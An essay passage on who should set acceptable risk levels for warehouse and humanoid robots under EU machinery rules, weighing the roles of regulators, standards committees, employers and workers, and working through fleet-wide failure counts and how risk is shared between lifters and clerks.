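The law does not set a numerical risk limit, so the manufacturer first decides when the warehouse robot is safe enough. Regulators, standards committees, employers and exposed workers also have some claim to a say in that decision.

Regulators can set the same minimum for everyone, and voters can hold the responsible politicians to account. But a single numerical limit would suit neither a bread slicer nor a humanoid, and legislators would have to update it as the technology changed. These are good reasons to leave most of the detail to standards committees, whose members know how the machines work.

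A committee also has to make value judgments, however. At the proposed pain limits for factory arms, a contact would cause at least slight pain to about three-quarters of workers. Somebody had to decide that this was acceptable, which can't be determined by measurement alone. Novanta describes the humanoid working group as bringing together manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts, but doesn't mention representatives of the people who will work alongside the robots. Others can object in the later rounds of comments, although manual workers are unlikely to follow them.

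Employers know their own sites best. They can widen an aisle, slow the robots during a shift change or keep new staff away from them. But they also gain from faster work, which gives them a reason to accept more risk to other people. The regulation lets EU countries set their own rules to protect people who use machinery, as long as these don't require changes to a machine that conflict with EU law. National rules can therefore limit what employers choose.

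Workers bear the injuries and often see the close calls. The European Union's regulation entitles users to information about remaining risks, but doesn't give an individual worker a veto over the robot. One reason not to rely on individual consent is that a worker can't consent for a colleague in the same aisle. Another is that someone who fears losing a job may accept risks they would otherwise refuse. A works council or trade union could negotiate for the whole group, reducing the pressure on individuals.

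People also disagree about very small risks. Some argue that a risk below a certain level is negligible and that nobody should have to reduce it further. Money and attention are limited, so a company that spends heavily on removing a one-in-a-million danger may neglect a loose shelf that is far more likely to hurt someone. People also accept small risks every day, for instance when they cross a road.

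This argument depends heavily on the exposure unit. The upper end of performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours, which may sound negligible for a single robot but adds up across a fleet. Figure AI forecasts more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029, according to Thubron. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, together they would have about 400 dangerous failures a year at that rate. A worker may also face dozens of individually negligible hazards whose combined risk is not negligible.

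The regulation does not define a negligible level of risk. It requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or, if that isn't possible, to minimise all relevant risks. But they must also judge whether a risk needs reducing, which gives them some discretion over when to stop.

A stronger objection is that the people exposed to the risk may not share the benefit. Someone who crosses a road to get lunch bears the risk and also benefits. In the warehouse, the owner saves on wages and customers may get cheaper deliveries, while the person working beside the robot could be hurt and may eventually lose their job to it. A small average risk can therefore be unfair even if the total benefit is large.

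The objection is weaker if the robot makes the same worker safer. Suppose lifting crates injures 2% of the workers who do it each year. If robots take over half the lifting and their falls injure 0.1% of the staff each year, a lifter's annual risk drops to about 1.1%. But the risk for a clerk who works in the same aisle and never lifted crates rises by 0.1 percentage points. A staff-wide average would hide this difference, so the employer should calculate the change in risk separately for each group and consult the clerks as well as the lifters.
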